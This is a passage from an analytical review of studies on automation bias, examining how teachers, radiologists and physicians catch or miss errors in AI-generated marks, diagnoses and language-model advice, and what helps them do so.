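The teachers didn't need to know the subject, because the list showed which answers were correct. They could refute close to 100% of the errors (k in the earlier formula), so ignorance of the subject can't explain the missed corrections. Better awareness of gaps in their subject knowledge would not have helped them.

Anchoring and deference can therefore lead experts to miss errors even when they have the knowledge to catch them. Carelessness may also have contributed, since the survey took about seven minutes, the researchers gave only €0.50 to charity per completed survey, and the marks affected no real students. But carelessness alone can't explain why the AI label made a difference. If teachers read less carefully because they thought AI had done the marking, that would itself be automation bias.

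Chen's mammography study also suggests that experts can miss errors they have the skill to catch. Without AI, the readers detected a median of 71% of the 14 cancers, so they could probably see many of the ones they later missed with AI. Some of the difference will be ordinary variation between readings, and the readers may have become more cautious about recalling patients, but neither explanation involves a gap in their knowledge.

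Knowledge gaps may still matter, because Goulas and colleagues deliberately removed them from their study. A teacher marking real essays has no list of correct answers, and she could accept a wrong mark because her own misunderstanding leads her to the same one. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue might make teachers rely on AI more or prompt them to judge more independently.

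Experts don't always defer to AI more than to colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined radiologists' second readings of mammograms first read by either AI or another person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI rather than a person. Doubling the odds would, for example, raise a 50% chance to 67%.

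The teachers saw the same error under both labels, so only the label could have caused the difference. In the screening study, however, AI and the human readers made different mistakes, and AI's may have been easier to spot. Although reviewers caught more of AI's mistakes, final accuracy was lower when AI read first (81%) than when a person did (85%), because AI raised more false alarms to begin with.

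### What the researchers recorded about self-awareness

Dratsch and colleagues measured the radiologists' confidence in their own ratings and compared groups with different levels of experience. The least experienced group was the least confident and the most easily misled, but it was also the least skilled, so low confidence may not be why it was misled. To test whether awareness helped, researchers would need to check whether individual radiologists were less sure of the ratings they got wrong, and whether the radiologists who showed this pattern caught more of the system's errors.

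The other image-reading experiments recorded less about self-awareness. Povyakalo and colleagues had data only on whether readers decided to recall a patient. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, reading time and eye movements. In the aneurysm study, readers rated how suspicious a scan looked, which isn't the same as how much they trusted their own judgement, because a reader can be quite sure that a finding is borderline.

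Yu and colleagues' data come closest to what is needed, because the radiologists gave a probability for every condition, which shows how sure they were that it was present or absent. But the researchers used each radiologist's average error to try to predict who would benefit from AI. Like a Brier score, that measure combines how much radiologists know with how well they judge their own knowledge. Thirty-three of the radiologists read the same cases with and without AI, so one could check whether those who were confidently wrong on their own were also misled more often by the system.

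Goulas and colleagues asked teachers about the grader and their own technological literacy, but not how confident they were in their marks. Self-rated literacy is a kind of self-perceived expertise, and the AI label clearly affected teachers who rated theirs highly. But the researchers didn't test how much these teachers knew about technology, so their self-ratings may have been accurate. A confidence rating for each mark would have helped to distinguish a teacher who had come to believe that 5 was fair from one who suspected it should be 8 but didn't want to overrule the system.

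## Experts checking text written by language models

A language model's answer is harder to check than a score because it contains many claims, and any of them may fall in a gap in the reviewer's knowledge that she isn't aware of. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when a model's advice contained planted errors. In a study of dermatology questions, physicians never reached the right answer when they and the model had both started with a wrong one. Explanations and citations sometimes helped and sometimes made wrong answers more convincing. Lists of typical errors and warnings from other models can give a reviewer a reason to check something she doesn't doubt, but the evidence for them is still limited.

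### Many claims in one answer

The Greek teachers who reviewed a student's mark had one number to check and a list that showed what it should be. The physician who asks a language model about a bladder infection might get 20 claims about drugs, doses, tests and interactions, and no list. Suppose each claim has a chance e of being wrong, she catches any given error with chance c, and the n claims are independent. Then:

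chance that at least one error gets through = 1 − [1 − e(1 − c)]ⁿ

If 2% of claims are wrong and she catches 60% of errors, a third of 20-claim answers contain an error, and 15% still contain one after her review. For a single claim, the figure after review is 0.8%. (The earlier error-catching formula splits c into errors she can refute and errors she finds by looking things up.)

An answer can also be wrong because of what it leaves out, and a reviewer can name what is missing only if she knows about it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from engineering. Someone asked a model how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. A scientist who knew the work judged the answer accurate but incomplete because it didn't mention the main test, and also noticed that the tests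 were in the wrong order. A model developer who read the same answer noticed that crucial information was missing, but not that the order was wrong.

The text also includes reasons. A physician who saw only a recommendation of trimethoprim might wonder about the methotrexate, but here she reads the explanation about the low dose before she can raise the question. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies in his review tested this directly.

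### Planted errors after a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

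Three reviewers scored each case without knowing which group the physician belonged to. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

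The loss in the cases with errors was probably larger than these averages. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, an average loss of 14 points means about 28 points in each case with an error. But the errors could have affected the other cases too, for instance if a physician who spotted one then distrusted good advice.

Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much worse flawed advice is than no advice.

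All 44 physicians had taken the same 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, shows that the researchers planned it this way. The result shows that a model's errors can still mislead physicians after this training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because nobody tested untrained physicians on the same cases to see whether they would lose more than 14 points.

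An earlier Pakistani trial has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with access to a model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups had taken the training course, so the difference between them measures the effect of access to the model, although some researchers have taken it as a sign that preparing users matters. In an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 raised scores by only about two points, but the trials differed in too many other ways to attribute the larger gain in Pakistan to the course.

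Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning some physicians to take the course before the test and the rest to take it afterwards. I expect the course to help only modestly, if at all, with errors that fall in gaps in knowledge that physicians don't recognise, because a course on AI doesn't fill gaps in medical knowledge.

### When the physician and the model are both wrong

Most trials show only whether physicians did worse with bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what each physician thought before seeing the advice, which makes their study more useful here. They gave 46 physicians who worked in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw Llama-4 Scout's answer with the textbook and guideline passages it cited, and could change their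 own answers. The model's weights are public, so a hospital could run it on its own computers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published also make it possible to work out what happened in each combination of right and wrong starting answers:

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model right | 473 decisions, 467 right at the end | 171 decisions, 110 right at the end |
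| Model wrong | 48 decisions, 31 right at the end | 44 decisions, none right at the end |

The bottom right cell is the position of the physician with the false belief about methotrexate. In 44 decisions, she and the model both started with a wrong answer, and she never found the right one. The questions had several options, so her wrong answer may have differed from the model's, and the disagreement may sometimes have prompted her to reconsider.

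Physicians and the model also tended to get the same questions wrong. Physicians were wrong at first in 48% of the decisions where the model was wrong, compared with 27% of those where it was right. The physician's first answer and the model were both wrong in 44 decisions, but if their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened in about 27.

The usual measure of resistance to bad advice excludes these cases because it counts only people who start with the right answer. By that measure, the physicians resisted wrong advice 65% of the time (31 of 48). Across all decisions where the model was wrong, they ended up with the right answer 34% of the time (31 of 92).

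Physicians in the study were not allowed to look things up, which removed the main benefit of recognising a gap in their knowledge. The 44 decisions therefore involve both recognised and unrecognised gaps, and in a clinic the physicians might have resolved some of the recognised ones with a textbook.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether each cited passage supported the model's answer. Physicians' final answers varied widely with these judgements. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 decisions if she thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one did. When she had been wrong and the model was right, she ended up with the right answer in 77% of decisions if she thought at least one citation supported the model, and in 34% if she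 thought none did.

Chanda and colleagues think that physicians mistook relevance for support. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without establishing the claim. The methotrexate physician, for example, might read a genuine guideline on the safety of low weekly doses that doesn't mention trimethoprim. She would then feel that she had checked the claim, even though she had used only a source that the system picked. A drug reference she opened herself would have listed the interaction.

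This explanation is plausible, but the causation could run the other way. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already convinced by it may have read the passages generously. The groups are also small, and the study did not randomly assign citation quality. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that would vary the answer's correctness and the quality of its citations separately.

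### Whether specialists gain less and resist more

Specialists seem to gain less from a model's suggestions, mostly because they need them less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five rare blood diseases from admission records. Seven had recently finished residency, seven were attending physicians in other fields, and the rest were haematologists, seven attending and seven consultant. They diagnosed each disease first alone, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and again after reading the model's reasoning.

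The two less specialised groups improved significantly after seeing the list, but the two groups of haematologists, who had started well ahead, did not. Afterwards, the four groups did not differ significantly. With only seven physicians in each group, this is weak evidence that the differences had disappeared.

Physicians rarely improved when the model's list left out the correct diagnosis, which the researchers call a biased response. The odds of not improving were about 46 times as high as with a list that included it, but the 95% interval runs from 6 to almost 5,900. One would expect a large ratio even if nobody was misled, because a physician who was wrong before will usually still be wrong after reading a list without the right diagnosis. The analysis also grouped physicians who stayed the same with those who got worse, though only the second group shows harm. The study is good evidence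 that gains depend on the model being right, but much weaker evidence about how often a wrong list leads a physician to abandon a right diagnosis.

The physicians rated the biased responses as less useful, but they did so after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show whether the physicians had noticed the errors themselves.

Larger studies haven't found a clear effect of experience. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on difficult cases. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those who worked alone. The benefit didn't vary significantly with specialty, certification or years of experience, though the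 trial was too small to rule out real differences. A study of 42 orthopaedic physicians, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, similarly found no clear difference in benefit by seniority, but it was also too small to rule one out.

Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This figure can't show how often participants resisted wrong suggestions, because the 69 appear to be all the initially right answers in that group, including those where the suggestion was also right.

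The other kind of mistake, not adopting a correct suggestion, was far more common. In 178 responses the participant was initially wrong and GPT-5 was right, and in 93 of these the participant still didn't reach the right diagnosis. Some of these refusals may reflect unrecognised knowledge gaps, since a participant who recognised her gap would have had a good reason to take the suggestion seriously. Others may reflect distrust of the model, or a suggestion that didn't fit what the participant had noticed in the case.

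### Lists of diagnoses and step-by-step reasons

If a model shows its reasoning, an expert has more chances to notice a mistake. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step rationale that led to one diagnosis.

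| Format | Model's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right.)

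Step-by-step reasons gave the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that they help physicians find and correct a model's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who read the steps gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Some of the advantage may come from the model, which got one more case right out of 20 when it worked step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis.

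Step-by-step reasons still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all formats, but this also removed the cases where the format could have mattered most. I would treat the benefit as real for overall accuracy but unproven for catching errors.

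The result for ranked lists is more worrying, since a list of alternatives is supposed to stop physicians from settling on one diagnosis too early. When the first diagnosis was wrong, most radiologists gave it anyway, even though the right one was further down the list in three of those seven cases. The lists were only slightly longer than the step-by-step rationales, so length doesn't explain the result. Perhaps a list of five looks as though someone has already considered the alternatives. However, the percentages come from only a handful of cases, which differed between formats, and they include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone.

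Other evidence on explanations is also mixed. The rare-disease physicians didn't improve significantly when Yu, Chen and colleagues showed them the model's reasoning after its list, and the reasoning didn't reduce the effect of a wrong list. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

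How a model's explanation affects a reviewer probably depends on what she already knows. Suppose a model generates the incorrect advice that trimethoprim is safe with low-dose methotrexate because the low dose barely affects folate. A physician who half remembers that both drugs act on folate might notice the mention of folate and look up the combination. A physician who believes that only high doses of methotrexate matter would find that the explanation matches her own mistaken belief.

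### Lists of errors, and warnings from other models

Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave experts a list of common errors. Three NASA scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience helped build the list by evaluating a model's answers to questions about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team identified 20 error patterns in seven categories. The errors include made-up citations, invented technical terms, and failures to combine the findings of several papers.

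The team then watched ten other scientists evaluate answers about their own papers. The scientists noticed wrong and incomplete statements without prompting. The list "appeared to help them" notice problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and citation errors.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues are right to describe this cautiously, because they had no comparison group that read each answer a second time without a list, which might also have revealed overlooked errors. The scientists also knew the papers unusually well, having written them, so they had probably missed errors that they had the knowledge to catch. The study therefore suggests that a list can improve attention, but offers little evidence about gaps in knowledge.

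A list could still help with unrecognised gaps if its items require the reviewer to consult an outside source. The methotrexate physician would answer "Is every claim correct?" from her own false belief, but she would find the interaction if she had to answer "Have you looked up every pair of drugs in a reference?" This item would work much like the clinic rule that requires a database search. At a minute per claim, checking all of a 20-claim answer would take 20 minutes, so a practical list would have to name a few kinds of claim where errors are both likely and dangerous.

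Warnings can also come from other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three language models of different families, shown with a coloured traffic light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

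This is the best evidence so far that an outside signal can help experts with a model's flawed advice, because the researchers assigned the signal at random. It doesn't show which of the two signals mattered. It may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand, and other models may detect such errors easily. An error that a model makes by itself may come from a misconception common in medical writing, and the other three models could well make the same error. The traffic light would then be green, and a reviewer with the same misconception would have even less reason to check.

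### What people think they know after using a model

Working with a model may also change how people judge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people judged answers from language models. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In another, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI system displayed, and stayed there after they no longer had the system.

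Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions. In their first study, with 246 participants, people who used a language model scored about three points above a reference level but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Low scorers no longer overestimated themselves more than high scorers did. This may be weak evidence about people's insight into their own performance, because if a model brings everyone's scores closer together, low and high scorers have less room to differ in how far they misjudge themselves. The same arithmetic makes the Dunning-Kruger plot hard to interpret.

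Most participants in these experiments were not experts in the subjects they dealt with. Koch expects expertise to protect people, because experts have other evidence of how good they are, but this is a prediction of his model, not a finding. Bentegeac's trial of kidney specialists and their colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Participants were slightly more confident with the language model's suggestions than without them (a median rating of 7 against 6), but they were also right 20 percentage points more often, so there is no sign that the suggestions made them more overconfident.

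A survey of 319 people who use AI in their jobs comes closer to professional review. According to Koch, those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output, while those more confident in their own ability reported thinking more critically. The second result could be encouraging for expert review, since experts tend to be confident. But the survey relied on people's own reports of their effort and confidence and did not measure how many errors they caught.

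### Whether these results apply to newer models

Several of these studies used models that were already old by late 2026. GPT-4 and GPT-4o make mistakes that their successors often don't. The dermatology study gives an idea of the difference. Llama-4 Scout correctly answered about 86% of the questions eligible for the physicians' test, while GPT-5 with the same retrieval system correctly answered 93% of a slightly larger set, which is about half the error rate. Newer models have since succeeded GPT-5.

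Results from the trials with planted errors depend least on the model's age, because researchers chose the errors. Physicians' reactions to a fluent but wrong recommendation probably haven't changed much since 2025. But these trials can't show how often a current model is wrong, or whether its own mistakes are harder to spot than the ones researchers planted.

Experts may find the errors of newer models harder to notice. In the dermatology study, physicians had more often been wrong themselves where the model was wrong. If newer models mainly stop making mistakes on questions that experts find easy, a larger share of the remaining errors will fall in gaps in experts' knowledge. Reviewers may also be less attentive to a system that is nearly always right, as the fact-checkers were when the system's certainty was high. However, language models sometimes fail on things that people find simple,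 and those errors would still be easy to notice. None of these experiments compared how well the same experts caught the natural errors of an older and a newer model.

Patients may be better off with a more accurate model even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. In the earlier calculation, 2% of claims were wrong and the physician caught 60% of the errors, so 15% of 20-claim answers still contained an error after review. If a newer model gets 0.5% of claims wrong and she catches 30% of those errors, the figure falls to 7%. The number of errors she catches falls much faster, from 24 per 100 answers to three.

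Her false beliefs would then do harm mainly by leading her to reject correct advice. This was already happening in the dermatology study. Chanda and colleagues note that physicians with the model's help did no better than the model alone. This is because the physicians were right on 31 of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong, but wrong on 67 where it was right. GPT-5 alone had the right diagnosis among its top three in 77.1% of the kidney cases, almost 20 percentage points more than the participants who saw its suggestions. Both studies used tidy written questions. In a clinic, the physician can examine the patient and may know things that nobody typed into the model, so the comparison could come out differently there.
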